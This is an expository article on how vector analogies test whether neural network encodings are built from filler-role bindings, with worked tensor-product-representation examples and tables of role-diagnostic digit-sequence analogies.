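# Vector analogies as tests of role-based structure in neural network encodings

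## Fillers, roles and vector analogies

A vector analogy is an equation of the form a - b = c - d, where each letter is a vector, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an input such as a word, a sentence or a row of digits. The best-known example is king - queen = man - woman. If it holds, replacing "king" with "queen" shifts the network's representation by the same distance and in the same direction as replacing "man" with "woman". Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, use these equations to test whether a network represents an input as a collection of parts, each with its own position or function.

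### A network that copies digits

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple numerical units. A unit's value for a given input is its activation, and the vector of activations at a given layer and position is a hidden state, or encoding, of that input.

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, trained small networks on a task that sounds trivial: take in a sequence of one to six digits, such as 4,3,7,9,6, and produce the same sequence again. Each network has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives the digits one at a time, from left to right, and updates its hidden state after each. In the simplest recurrent network (one that feeds its previous state back into itself) the update is

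new state = f(U · current digit + V · previous state),

where U and V are matrices of weights that training adjusts, and f squashes each number into a fixed range. McCoy and colleagues used a more elaborate update, the gated recurrent unit, but the flow of information is the same. After the last digit the encoder hands its final hidden state to the decoder, which has to produce the whole sequence from that one vector.

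The network in McCoy, Linzen and colleagues' online demonstration, *Uncovering compositional structure in neural networks*, correctly copies over 99% of sequences that were not in its training set. It cannot be reciting a memorised list, because the training set held only 40,000 of the roughly 1.1 million possible sequences of one to six digits. The vector must therefore encode both which digits occurred and where. How it does so is not clear from the list of activations, because nothing in it is visibly "the third digit".

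### From parallelograms to word vectors

The idea of solving analogies by subtraction comes from psychology. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, treated concepts as points in a space. In their model, "a is to b as c is to d" means the step from a to b has the same length and direction as the step from c to d, so the four points form a parallelogram. Given a, b and c, the ideal d lies at c - a + b.

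They tested this on 30 mammals, which the psychologist Nancy Henley had already placed in a three-dimensional space based on people's ratings of how dissimilar the animals were. Thirty-five students ranked four possible answers to problems such as "rat is to pig as goat is to ___", where the options were chimpanzee, cow, rabbit and sheep. Their first choice was the animal nearest the ideal point 70.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. In the same paper, Rumelhart and Abrahamson assigned eight kinship terms by hand to the corners of a cube. Adding the step from "son" to "daughter" to the position of "uncle" gives the corner marked "aunt".

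Forty years later Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found parallelograms in word vectors that nobody had designed to contain them. They trained a recurrent network on 320 million words of broadcast news to predict the next word, and took one vector per word from its input weights. King - man + woman was very close to queen, so king - queen ≈ man - woman. On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms ("year" is to "years" as "law" is to what?), their best vectors gave the right word, out of a vocabulary of 82,000, 39.6% of the time.

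In the same year, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, presented a training method that needed much less computation, now known as word2vec, and a larger analogy test. One version of word2vec correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. These scores somewhat overstate how well the geometry works, because the search for the fourth word excludes the three words in the question. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, note that the predicted point is often closest to one of those three words.

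Psychologists still argue about whether the parallelogram describes how people make analogies. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) reports that people's judgments of how similar two relations are break rules that distances in a space obey, such as symmetry. Liu and colleagues found that analogies completed by large language models fit parallelograms better than those completed by people, and that people also tend to rate the models' analogies higher. They measured the fit in a separate set of word vectors, so the result describes the words the models chose and doesn't show how their hidden states are arranged. The psychological dispute matters little to someone using analogies to inspect a network, because the test depends on how that network arranges its own vectors.

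McCoy and colleagues offer one explanation for why the king–queen equation would hold. They split each word into two parts, a value for status and a value for gender. The vector for "king" is then the sum of a "royal" vector and a "male" vector, and the vector for "queen" is the sum of the same "royal" vector and a "female" vector. "Man" and "woman" also differ only in gender, but both have "commoner" as their status.

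If word vectors are sums of attribute vectors, so that king is royal plus male and woman is commoner plus female, then king − queen must equal man − woman. The royal part cancels in the first difference and the commoner part cancels in the second, leaving male − female in both. Finding that the equation roughly holds is weaker evidence that word vectors are such sums, because the analyst chose the two attributes after seeing the words.

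### The binding problem

Much interpretability research assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which "dogs" has the vector [2.0, -0.3], "jump" has [0.6, 1.8], and "dogs jump" has their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. But addition ignores order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, so they get the same sum, and a network that relied on it could not distinguish who is chasing whom. The same problem arises with 4 - 7 and 7 - 4. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the question of how a network, biological or artificial, records which pieces of information go together.

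The two sentences could be distinguished by giving every combination of filler and role its own vector, so that cats-as-subject and cats-as-object have unrelated vectors. But 20,000 words and ten positions would then need 200,000 vectors, and nothing in those vectors would show that cats-as-subject and cats-as-object involve the same animal. McCoy and colleagues think language models probably don't work this way.

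The alternative is to build each combination from two kinds of reusable pieces. A *filler* is a content element of the input, such as a digit or a word. A *role* is the position or function it occupies, such as "second" or "subject". A *binding* is the pairing of one filler with one role, and also the vector that represents the pair. "Cats chase dogs" then becomes cats:subject + chase:verb + dogs:object, and the order of the bindings no longer matters. Spoken numbers work like this too. English speakers say 8,784 from the thousands down and Malagasy speakers say it from the units up, but both pair the same digits with the same powers of ten.

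Positions do not come with labels, however, and there are several ways to assign them. A *role scheme* is a rule that gives a role to every element of an input. McCoy and colleagues considered six for digit sequences. Applied to 2,8,7,6,7,9 they give:

| Role scheme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
| Right-to-left | 6th from end | 5th from end | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last |
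| Bidirectional | (1, 6) | (2, 5) | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | (5, 2) | (6, 1) |
| Neighbours | #_8 | 2_7 | 8_6 | 7_7 | 6_9 | 7_# |
| Tree position | LL | LR | RLL | RLRL | RLRR | RR |
| Bag of words | r0 | r0 | r0 | r0 | r0 | r0 |

A bidirectional role pairs a digit's count from the left with its count from the right. The neighbour scheme's roles, which are called Wickelroles in the literature, give the digits on either side, so 2_7 means "after a 2 and before a 7", and # marks an edge of the sequence. The tree labels are paths down a branching diagram, with L for a left branch and R for a right one. A fixed procedure builds the tree here by grouping digits according to their values. The bag of words gives every digit the same role, so it records that 7 occurs twice but not where.

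These rival hypotheses about a network have different consequences. Adding a digit to the end of the sequence changes every right-to-left role but leaves the left-to-right roles unchanged. Under bidirectional roles, a one-digit sequence needs the role "first and also last", which rarely occurs in training. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be why their copying network, though reliable on other inputs, fails on most one-digit inputs. The neighbour scheme needs a role for every pair of possible neighbours, which is manageable for ten digits but impractical for the vocabulary of English.

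### Tensor product representations

So far a binding such as 7:third is only notation. Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, gave it a form that a network could hold, the tensor product representation (TPR). Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. The binding of the two is their tensor product f ⊗ r, which for plain vectors is a table of numbers: the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of f times the j-th number of r. The encoding of the whole input is the sum of these tables. For the sequence 2,1,7, an example from Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, the TPR with left-to-right roles is

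f(2) ⊗ r(1st) + f(1) ⊗ r(2nd) + f(7) ⊗ r(3rd).

For example, let f(2) = (1, 0), f(1) = (0, 1) and f(7) = (1, 1), and let r(1st) = (1, 0, 0), r(2nd) = (1, 1, 0) and r(3rd) = (0, 0, 1). For the sequence 2,1,7, the three tables add up to one with the rows (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). The sequence 2,7,1 has a different encoding, with the rows (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Adding the filler vectors alone gives (2, 2) for both sequences.

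The fillers can also be recovered, by an operation called unbinding. For each role j, find a vector u(j) whose dot product with r(j) is 1 and with every other role vector is 0. Multiplying the table by u(j) wipes out every binding except the one wanted:

(Σ f(i) ⊗ r(i)) u(j) = Σ f(i) (r(i) · u(j)) = f(j),

where f(i) now means the filler in role i. In the example u(2nd) is (0, 1, 0), and multiplying the table for 2,1,7 by it returns (0, 1), the vector for the digit 1. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Smolensky adds the condition that each role has only one filler. A bag of words violates it by design: all the digits share r0, and unbinding returns the sum of their vectors with the order gone.

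A real hidden state will not look like a neat table. It has its own length, and training may have mixed its activations in any number of ways. Researchers therefore work with a linearly transformed TPR,

h = W vec(Σ f ⊗ r) + b,

where h is the hidden state, vec lays the table out as one long vector, W is a matrix and b is a constant vector (unrelated to the b of an analogy). W can stretch, rotate and resize the code, and b shifts it. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of letters. If A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, the simplest TPR encodes CA as [3, 1], which anyone can read. After a transformation the numbers may look like noise, yet the points for the different letter pairs still form the same regular grid, seen at a slant. To unbind from h, one first subtracts b and undoes W, which works as long as W has not collapsed distinct tables into one.

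Smolensky proposed a way to build a network that handles symbols. The digit-copying network, by contrast, was trained only to copy digits correctly, and none of its components stores filler or role vectors or computes a tensor product. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues hypothesised that such networks learn TPRs anyway, but their evidence was mixed. TPRs trained to imitate the networks' encodings matched those of the left-to-right digit copier very closely, whereas the encodings of four sentence-encoding models looked largely like bags of words. By 2026, McCoy and colleagues had also reported close matches in seven large language models.

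A vector analogy is a much simpler way to test whether a network uses a filler-role code without having been designed to. It needs only four encodings and some subtraction.

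## Why a filler-role encoding makes analogies hold

The digit sequences 2,5,7 and 2,1,7 differ only in the second position, and 3,5,0 and 3,1,0 differ in the same way. If a network encodes digits as a TPR with left-to-right roles, replacing the 1 with a 5 should shift both encodings by the same amount. With h(2,5,7) as the encoding of 2,5,7, the analogy is

h(2,5,7) - h(2,1,7) = h(3,5,0) - h(3,1,0).

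Zhang and McCoy use this example to show that the equation follows from the form of the encoding alone.

### How the shared parts cancel

A linearly transformed TPR encodes 2,5,7 as

h(2,5,7) = W vec(f(2) ⊗ r(1st) + f(5) ⊗ r(2nd) + f(7) ⊗ r(3rd)) + b.

The operation vec only rearranges numbers and W is a matrix, so both act on each binding separately:

h(2,5,7) = W vec(f(2) ⊗ r(1st)) + W vec(f(5) ⊗ r(2nd)) + W vec(f(7) ⊗ r(3rd)) + b.

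The encoding of 2,1,7 has the same terms, except that f(1) replaces f(5). Subtracting it removes the binding for 2, the binding for 7 and the constant b. What remains is

W vec(f(5) ⊗ r(2nd)) - W vec(f(1) ⊗ r(2nd)) = W vec((f(5) - f(1)) ⊗ r(2nd)).

This expression doesn't depend on the 2 or the 7. Subtracting h(3,1,0) from h(3,5,0) removes the 3 and the 0 and leaves the same expression, so the two offsets are equal.

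The argument also covers several replacements at once. If a and b differ in a set of slots, their offset is W applied to the sum of the filler differences in those slots, each bound to its role. The analogy holds whenever c and d differ by the same replacements in the same slots. In their test, Zhang and McCoy replaced one to three of six positions. The argument also applies to inputs of different lengths, if the extra element leaves the other roles unchanged. In the 2018 paper, McCoy and colleagues subtract "I see" from "I see now". Under left-to-right roles, this leaves only the binding now:third, as does subtracting "you know" from "you know now".

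A two-digit example can be checked by hand. Let the filler vectors be f(1) = (0, 1), f(2) = (1, 0), f(3) = (2, 1) and f(5) = (1, 2), and let the role vectors be r(1st) = (1, 0) and r(2nd) = (1, 1). For the sequence 2,5, the binding of 2 is a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the binding of 5 has rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). Their sum has rows (2, 1) and (2, 2), which vec lays out as (2, 1, 2, 2). Let W have rows (1, 2, 0, -1) and (-1, 1, 2, 1), and let b be (5, -3). Multiplying by W gives (2, 5), and adding b gives the encoding (7, 2).

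| Sequence | Sum of bindings, laid out by vec | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 2,5 | (2, 1, 2, 2) | (7, 2) |
| 2,1 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (5, -1) |
| 3,5 | (3, 1, 3, 2) | (8, 3) |
| 3,1 | (2, 0, 2, 1) | (6, 0) |

The offsets from 2,1 to 2,5 and from 3,1 to 3,5 are both (2, 3). With a, b, c and d in the order of the table, the predicted fourth term is c - a + b = (8, 3) - (7, 2) + (5, -1) = (6, 0), which is the encoding of 3,1.

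In this example, W squeezes four numbers into two, so the original table can't be reconstructed from the encoding and unbinding would fail, but the analogy still holds. This matters in practice because the TPRs that Zhang and McCoy fitted to simple recurrent networks have 4,096 entries, while the networks' hidden states have 256. To unbind, they had to estimate an approximate inverse of W. The analogy requires neither an inverse nor linearly independent role vectors. It is therefore a weaker test than unbinding, because a network can pass it even when its encoding no longer determines which digit was in which position.

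Real hidden states are at best close to TPRs. If each encoding is a TPR plus an error e, the TPR parts cancel and the residual is the length of e(a) - e(b) - e(c) + e(d). This can't exceed the sum of the four errors' lengths, and it may be much smaller, since any error that a shares with b, or c with d, also cancels.

### From closed analogies back to a sum

Does the implication run the other way? Suppose an analyst knows nothing about how a network builds its encodings, but finds that every analogy closes, meaning that the equation holds exactly. Let the input have two slots, containing x and y, and let the analyst have the complete grid, with every possible x combined with every possible y. Pick any filler as a reference for each slot and write it as o. One of the closed analogies is

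h(x,y) - h(o,y) = h(x,o) - h(o,o),

and moving one term across gives

h(x,y) = h(x,o) + h(o,y) - h(o,o).

No term on the right depends on both x and y. Define u(x) = h(x,o) - h(o,o) and v(y) = h(o,y) - h(o,o), and the equation becomes

h(x,y) = h(o,o) + u(x) + v(y).

This encoding is slot-additive, meaning that it is the sum of a constant, a vector that depends only on the first slot, and a vector that depends only on the second. In the numerical example, with 2 and 1 as the reference digits, h(3,5) should equal h(3,1) + h(2,5) - h(2,1). The right-hand side is (6, 0) + (7, 2) - (5, -1) = (8, 3), which matches the table.

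With more slots, the argument changes one slot at a time, from o,o,o to x,o,o, then to x,y,o and then to x,y,z. Because all the analogies hold, each step is the same vector as it would be with o in every other slot. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) proves, for any number of slots, that an encoding is additive if and only if the difference between the encodings of two inputs never depends on what the inputs have in common. The paper applies this result to vision-language models such as CLIP, which represent images and captions in the same vector space.

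Requiring every analogy to hold greatly restricts an encoding. There are a million six-digit sequences, but a slot-additive encoding of them has only 55 free vectors, one for the constant and nine for each position. Trager and colleagues show that such encodings span at most 1 + Σ(n(i) - 1) dimensions, where n(i) is the number of possible fillers for slot i, however long the hidden state is. Zhang and McCoy studied sentences of the form "the *subject* will *verb* the *object*", with five possible verbs and 77 occupations as possible subjects and objects. If a model encoded those 29,645 sentences additively, its encodings would fit in 157 dimensions. Vectors chosen without regard to the slots would almost never fit in so few.

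The proof assumes that the analogies hold exactly for every combination of fillers, which experiments don't establish. Zhang and McCoy sampled 1,000 quadruples for each of their digit networks, so an untested combination could still break the pattern. Small deviations from exact equality are less of a problem. If every quadruple that changes a single slot has a residual of at most ε, then every encoding of an input with k slots lies within (k - 1)ε of a slot-additive one. For six digits, that is five times the largest residual.

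Even exact equality doesn't determine the slot vectors uniquely. Someone could add (10, 10) to every first-position vector and subtract it from every second-position vector without changing any encoding. So the vector for "cats as subject" has meaning only in comparison with the vectors for other subjects. Trager and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the vectors in each slot to sum to zero. In the example, the average of the four encodings is (6.5, 1). Relative to that average, a 3 in first position adds (0.5, 0.5) and a 5 in second position adds (1, 1.5), which again gives (8, 3) for the sequence 3,5. When an encoding isn't additive, the same averaging finds the additive encoding with the smallest total squared distance from it, so an analyst can measure how far a network's encoding is from being additive.

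### Unrelated vectors pass as well

Additivity across slots places no condition on how the vectors in different slots relate to each other. A code with an unrelated vector p for every pairing of a digit with a position is also a sum:

h(2,5,7) = p(2,1st) + p(5,2nd) + p(7,3rd) + b.

Subtracting h(2,1,7) from h(2,5,7) leaves p(5,2nd) - p(1,2nd), and subtracting h(3,1,0) from h(3,5,0) leaves the same vector. Every analogy of this kind holds exactly, even though the vectors for 5 in second and third position, p(5,2nd) and p(5,3rd), are unrelated.

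This encoding is also a linearly transformed TPR. Suppose each of the ten digits has a filler vector of length ten with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, and each of six positions has a role vector of length six of the same kind. The binding f(5) ⊗ r(2nd) is then a table of ten rows and six columns with a 1 in one cell and 0 everywhere else. Each binding has its 1 in a different cell, and after vec flattens the table, each cell corresponds to a different column of W. If the column for the cell of 5 in second position is p(5,2nd), then W maps that binding to p(5,2nd). The 60 columns can be any 60 vectors, so W can produce any choice of vectors for the 60 digit-position pairs.

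The construction works whenever the filler vectors are linearly independent and the role vectors are too. Suppose a weighted sum of bindings, Σ w(i,j) f(i) ⊗ r(j), is zero. Unbinding each role j then gives Σ w(i,j) f(i) = 0, where the sum is over i. Since the filler vectors are independent, every weight must be zero, so the bindings are independent too. A linear map can send independent vectors to any vectors we choose, so some W sends each binding to the vector that the unrelated code assigns it.

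For inputs with a fixed set of slots, then, three conditions are equivalent: the encoding satisfies every such analogy, it is slot-additive, and some linearly transformed TPR reproduces it. Passing the test shows that the encoding is a sum of separate contributions from each slot, but it can't show that the network reuses one representation of "5" in more than one slot.

Fitting a TPR to the network doesn't show that its encoding combines separate fillers and roles either. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that a fitted TPR can treat each filler-role pair as an indivisible unit, and Zhang and McCoy's fits allow this. Their sentences use 82 words as fillers, with filler vectors of length 128 or 256, and three roles, with role vectors of length four. The filler vectors can all be linearly independent, and so can the role vectors, which means that W could reproduce any set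 of pair vectors. Zhang and McCoy deliberately made the role vectors longer than the number of roles because unbinding requires independent roles, but this also removes one of the constraints that would rule out a code whose pair vectors are unrelated.

### Using the same filler in different roles

A stronger kind of compositionality would require "cats" to contribute the same filler vector to a sentence whether it is the subject or the object. The vectors that bind "cats" to these two roles must still differ. If binding added the filler vector to the role vector, a sequence's encoding would be the sum of all its filler and role vectors, and 2,1,7 would be indistinguishable from 2,7,1. In a TPR, the bindings share the filler vector, and each role transforms it differently. For a given role r, W vec(f ⊗ r) can be written as M(r) f, where the matrix M(r) depends on the role but not the filler.

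This has observable consequences when the filler vectors are short relative to the number of fillers. They can't then all be independent, and any relation between them has to reappear in every role. The numerical example has four digits with filler vectors of length two. Multiplying each digit's binding by W, and leaving out the constant, gives:

| Digit | In first position | In second position |
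|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2) | (-1, 3) |
| 2 | (1, -1) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (2, 0) | (5, 3) |
| 5 | (1, 3) | (1, 6) |

The filler vectors happen to satisfy f(3) - f(5) = f(2) - f(1), since both differences are (1, -1). Both differences become (1, -3) in first position and (4, -3) in second position, so they remain equal to each other in each position. Someone who had seen every digit in first position, and 1, 2 and 5 in second position, could therefore work out the vector for a 3 in second position: (1, 6) + (3, 0) - (-1, 3) = (5, 3).

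If we replace that entry with an arbitrary vector, say (-4, 9), the encoding is still a sum with one vector per slot, so every analogy that swaps digits within slots and keeps everything else fixed still holds. But the prediction that an analogy among the first-position vectors also holds among the second-position vectors fails. For words, the corresponding prediction is that if king - queen = man - woman holds among the subject vectors, it should also hold among the object vectors, provided that the matrix for the subject role doesn't discard any information about the filler.

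Few fillers will be related this neatly. Both McCoy and colleagues and Zhang and McCoy test for reuse more generally, by fitting a TPR with some bindings withheld and checking whether it predicts them. Reuse is also a matter of degree, which depends on how long the filler vectors need to be. If 77 nouns need vectors of length 76, a noun's behaviour in one role tells us almost nothing about its behaviour in another, but if length ten is enough, a handful of nouns seen in both roles determines how the rest should behave.

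### What TPRs add to the linear representation hypothesis

Zhang and McCoy write the two hypotheses in parallel. For concepts C(1), ..., C(n), the linear representation hypothesis is

h = Σ emb(C(i)).

The TPR hypothesis is

h = Σ f(i) ⊗ r(i).

TPRs and the linear representation hypothesis both describe an encoding as a sum of vectors, so how they differ depends on what counts as a concept. If the concepts are single words, the linear representation hypothesis describes a bag of words. If they are "cats as subject", "chase as verb" and "dogs as object", it describes the encoding discussed above, in which each filler-role pair has its own unrelated vector. That encoding satisfies the same analogies as a TPR. If a network passes the analogy test, that is evidence for the claim the two hypotheses share, but it gives no reason to prefer TPRs.

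The case for TPRs has to come from elsewhere, and the main argument is that reusing vectors reduces the number needed. For 20,000 words in ten positions, 20,010 filler and role vectors replace 200,000 pair vectors. But this count leaves out W, which needs a column for every combination of a filler dimension and a role dimension. If the filler vectors have length 20,000 and the role vectors length ten, W has 200,000 columns and the saving disappears. With filler vectors of length 500, W has 5,000 columns. The saving therefore depends on short filler vectors, as does the predictive power of reuse. The argument is also much stronger for language than for small networks. Zhang and McCoy's digit-sequence networks handle 20 symbols in six positions, and a hidden state with 256 numbers could easily accommodate 120 unrelated vectors.

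Zhang and McCoy's other argument uses linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a piece of information from a hidden state with a single matrix multiplication. They trained recurrent networks to reverse sequences, then trained probes to identify the symbol in each position of the input. For the first position, the probes were right only 58.7% of the time on a gated recurrent unit and 65.9% on an LSTM. Yet when they gave the networks' decoders encodings from a fitted TPR, the decoders produced the entire reversed sequence correctly more than 99.9% of the time. They conclude that TPRs capture structure that the linear representation hypothesis misses.

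The result is evidence against the view that a linear probe can always recover each concept, but not against a sum of pair vectors, because the fitted TPR is such a sum. Zhang and McCoy also built probes directly from the fitted TPR, and these did no better at the same position on the gated recurrent unit, at 57.3%. They suggest that roles share structure, because such probes generally succeed while all using one set of filler vectors. But with 20 filler vectors of length 64, one set can serve every role even when the pair vectors are unrelated. Successfully predicting withheld bindings would be much better evidence of shared structure.

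### Why training might produce additive encodings

Trager and colleagues offer a probabilistic reason why a network trained on an ordinary task would add up its slots. Their argument applies to models like CLIP, which score how well a caption matches an image by taking the dot product of their vectors. The exponential of this score gives a probability, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so caption vectors are slot-additive exactly when the slots are independent given the image, according to the model's probabilities (and provided the image vectors span the whole space). For captions that pair a colour with "bike" or "house", independence means that, given the image, the colour word carries no further information about the object word. This may fail for "green house", because the combination has a meaning of its own.

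In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider images with several concepts, such as shape and colour. A linear classifier for each concept is trained on only some of the combinations. They require the classifiers to be able to output every combination, to classify the unseen ones correctly, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set is used.

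For concepts with two values each, Uselis and colleagues prove that these requirements force the encoding to be a sum of one vector per concept, with the offset for each concept at right angles to the offsets for the others. The proof uses a known result that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes when the data is separable and the loss is of this kind. Because the probabilities must be identical, every training example then lies exactly on the edge of that margin. Changing one concept can't move an example relative to the boundaries for the others, so each change must be a fixed shift. With six two-valued concepts there are 64 combinations, and the theorem applies if any 33 of them may serve as the training set. It also applies to sets of seven, made up of one combination and the six that differ from it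 in a single concept. Conversely, additive encodings with offsets at right angles meet the requirements.

The assumption of identical probabilities across training sets is an idealisation, as Uselis and colleagues acknowledge, and real models only partly match the prediction. In CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of image models, the best additive approximation accounted for 40–60% of the variation in the encodings along the directions that the classifiers use, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Models with more additive encodings also did better on unseen combinations, which fits the theory. Vector analogies couldn't confirm the right angles, because an invertible W can change every angle without breaking any analogy.

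Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found a much closer match in small transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They generated data from five hidden processes and merged the five outputs at each step into a single symbol, so nothing in the data marked the parts. To predict the next symbol, a network has to track the state of each process. It could use a separate two-dimensional subspace for each process, for a total of ten dimensions, or represent every combination of states jointly, which takes 3⁵ - 1 = 242 dimensions.

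The joint code is a tensor product that multiplies the contents of different slots together, unlike the kind Smolensky proposed. Changing one process therefore shifts the encoding by an amount that depends on the other four, and analogies between processes fail. Shai and colleagues' separate subspaces add up across slots, as a TPR does, and the transformers learned this encoding. During training, the number of dimensions needed to cover 95% of the variation in their activations fell to about ten, compared with 135 for the joint code. Larger models gave similar results, even though they had more than enough room for all 242 dimensions.

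Separate subspaces lose no information as long as the processes are independent given the symbols seen so far. When Shai and colleagues used processes that broke this condition, the transformers still began with the additive code, which made their predictions less accurate, and only later expanded towards the joint one. Training can therefore favour additive encodings even where they aren't the most accurate. Neither this result nor the theorem of Uselis and colleagues gives a reason to expect a network to reuse the same vectors across slots. Both concern how a network keeps its slots separate, which it can do with a completely different set of vectors in each slot.

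## Choosing analogies that tell role schemes apart

The analogy h(2,5,7) - h(2,1,7) = h(3,5,0) - h(3,1,0) holds whether a network counts positions from the left or from the right, because the second digit of a three-digit sequence is also second from the end. When all four inputs have the same length, each left-to-right role matches exactly one right-to-left role, so the analogy can't distinguish the two schemes. Zhang and McCoy replaced digits within six-digit sequences. A network that passes their test encodes a sequence as a sum of contributions from each position, but it could be counting those positions from either end.

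To tell role schemes apart, an analyst needs a *role-diagnostic analogy*, a quadruple whose equation holds under some schemes and fails under others. McCoy and colleagues built a set of these for their 2018 paper, using inputs of different lengths.

### Adding or removing an element

Their example is

I see now - I see = you know now - you know.

With left-to-right roles, both sides reduce to now:3rd, because I:1st and see:2nd cancel on the left and you:1st and know:2nd cancel on the right.

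With right-to-left roles, adding "now" changes the role of every word before it. The left side becomes

(I:3rd from end + see:2nd from end + now:last) - (I:2nd from end + see:last),

where nothing cancels. The right side is the same expression with "you" and "know" in place of "I" and "see", so the two sides have only now:last in common.

How badly the equation fails depends on the vectors. Let p3, p2 and p1 be the role vectors for third from end, second from end and last. Subtracting the right side from the left gives

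(f(I) - f(you)) ⊗ (p3 - p2) + (f(see) - f(know)) ⊗ (p2 - p1).

This is small if "I" and "you" have nearly the same filler vector and so do "see" and "know". It is also small if neighbouring positions have similar role vectors. An analogy that should fail can therefore nearly hold, especially when the analyst chooses words with similar meanings.

McCoy and colleagues use the same construction with digits in their online demonstration. One of their examples removes the last digit:

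4,6,2 - 4,6 = 3,9,2 - 3,9.

Under left-to-right roles, the left side is (4:1st + 6:2nd + 2:3rd) - (4:1st + 6:2nd) and the right side is (3:1st + 9:2nd + 2:3rd) - (3:1st + 9:2nd). Both reduce to 2:3rd. Under right-to-left roles, the 4 is third from the end in 4,6,2 but second from the end in 4,6, so the two terms containing 4 don't cancel.

Removing the first digit instead gives an analogy for right-to-left roles:

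4,6,2 - 6,2 = 4,3,9 - 3,9.

The left side is now (4:3rd from end + 6:2nd from end + 2:last) - (6:2nd from end + 2:last), and the right side is (4:3rd from end + 3:2nd from end + 9:last) - (3:2nd from end + 9:last). Both reduce to 4:3rd from end. Left-to-right roles fail here because the 6 is second in 4,6,2 and first in 6,2, so it does not cancel.

Ordinary numbers work the same way. A digit's value in a whole number depends on its distance from the right-hand end, so 462 - 62 and 439 - 39 are both 400. After a decimal point, it depends on the distance from the left, so .462 - .46 and .392 - .39 are both .002, but .462 - .62 and .439 - .39 are not equal.

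### Checking a quadruple

Rewriting a - b = c - d as a + d = b + c makes it quicker to see which role schemes an analogy fits. The analogy holds under a role scheme if a and d together have the same bindings as b and c together, with each binding occurring the same number of times on both sides. In the example 4,6,2 - 4,6 = 3,9,2 - 3,9, the left-to-right bindings of a and d are 4:1st, 6:2nd, 2:3rd, 3:1st and 9:2nd, and b and c have the same five.

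If the two lists of bindings match, the equation holds for any filler vectors, role vectors and linear map, because both sides add the same terms and include the constant twice. Otherwise, it holds only by a coincidence among the vectors. If every filler and every role has its own dimension, each binding has its own coordinate, and the two sums differ in the coordinate of any unmatched binding.

The table applies this check to six equations. The tree column uses McCoy and colleagues' procedure, which repeatedly takes the smallest digit other than the last, joins it to its right-hand neighbour, and uses that neighbour to represent the pair.

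| Equation | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Tree position | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,5,7 - 2,1,7 = 3,5,0 - 3,1,0 | holds | holds | holds | fails | fails | holds |
| 4,6,2 - 4,6 = 3,9,2 - 3,9 | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| 4,6,2 - 6,2 = 4,3,9 - 3,9 | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | holds |
| 1,5,6,2 - 1,5,6,3,7 = 4,8,5,6,2 - 4,8,5,6,3,7 | fails | fails | fails | holds | fails | holds |
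| 5,6 - 5,1,7 = 2,8,6 - 2,8,1,7 | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| 4,6,7 - 6,7 = 9,4,8 - 9,8 | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | holds |

The neighbour equation works because all four sequences contain the pair 5,6, so a change on one side of the pair doesn't affect the neighbours of digits on the other side. The tree equation replaces whole branches. The procedure groups 2,8,1,7 into the pairs 2,8 and 1,7, which replace the single digits 5 and 6 respectively. Similarly, replacing the subject "dogs" with "old dogs" in a sentence shifts every later word along by one but leaves its place in the grammatical tree unchanged.

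Bidirectional roles are harder to isolate because each one determines the length of the whole input. For example, a digit that is second from the left and third from the right must belong to a sequence of four. Its binding can therefore cancel only against a binding from another sequence of the same length. If the four inputs are not all the same length, the equation can hold only in the trivial cases where a = b and c = d, or a = c and b = d. A useful bidirectional analogy therefore always has four inputs of equal length, and any such analogy also holds for roles that count from only one end.

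### Why a bag of words passes them all

Every equation in the table holds for a bag of words, and no choice of digits could have avoided this. One role scheme is *finer* than another if an element's role under the first always determines its role under the second. Bidirectional roles are finer than both left-to-right and right-to-left roles, because "second from the left and third from the right" determines both "second from the left" and "third from the right". Every role scheme is finer than a bag of words, which gives every element the same role, r0.

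If an equation holds under a role scheme, it also holds under any coarser one. To prove this, let g map each fine role to the corresponding coarse role. Because the equation holds under the fine scheme, we can pair every binding x:s in a and d with an identical binding in b and c. Replacing each role s with g(s) turns both members of a pair into x:g(s), so the two lists still match. A bag of words is the case where g maps every role to r0.

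A coarse encoding is a fine encoding in which some role vectors are equal. Making role vectors equal preserves any cancellation that holds for all vectors, but it can also create new cancellations. An analogy that holds under the fine scheme therefore also holds under the coarse one, but the reverse can fail. For example, the equation in the second row holds under left-to-right roles but not under bidirectional roles.

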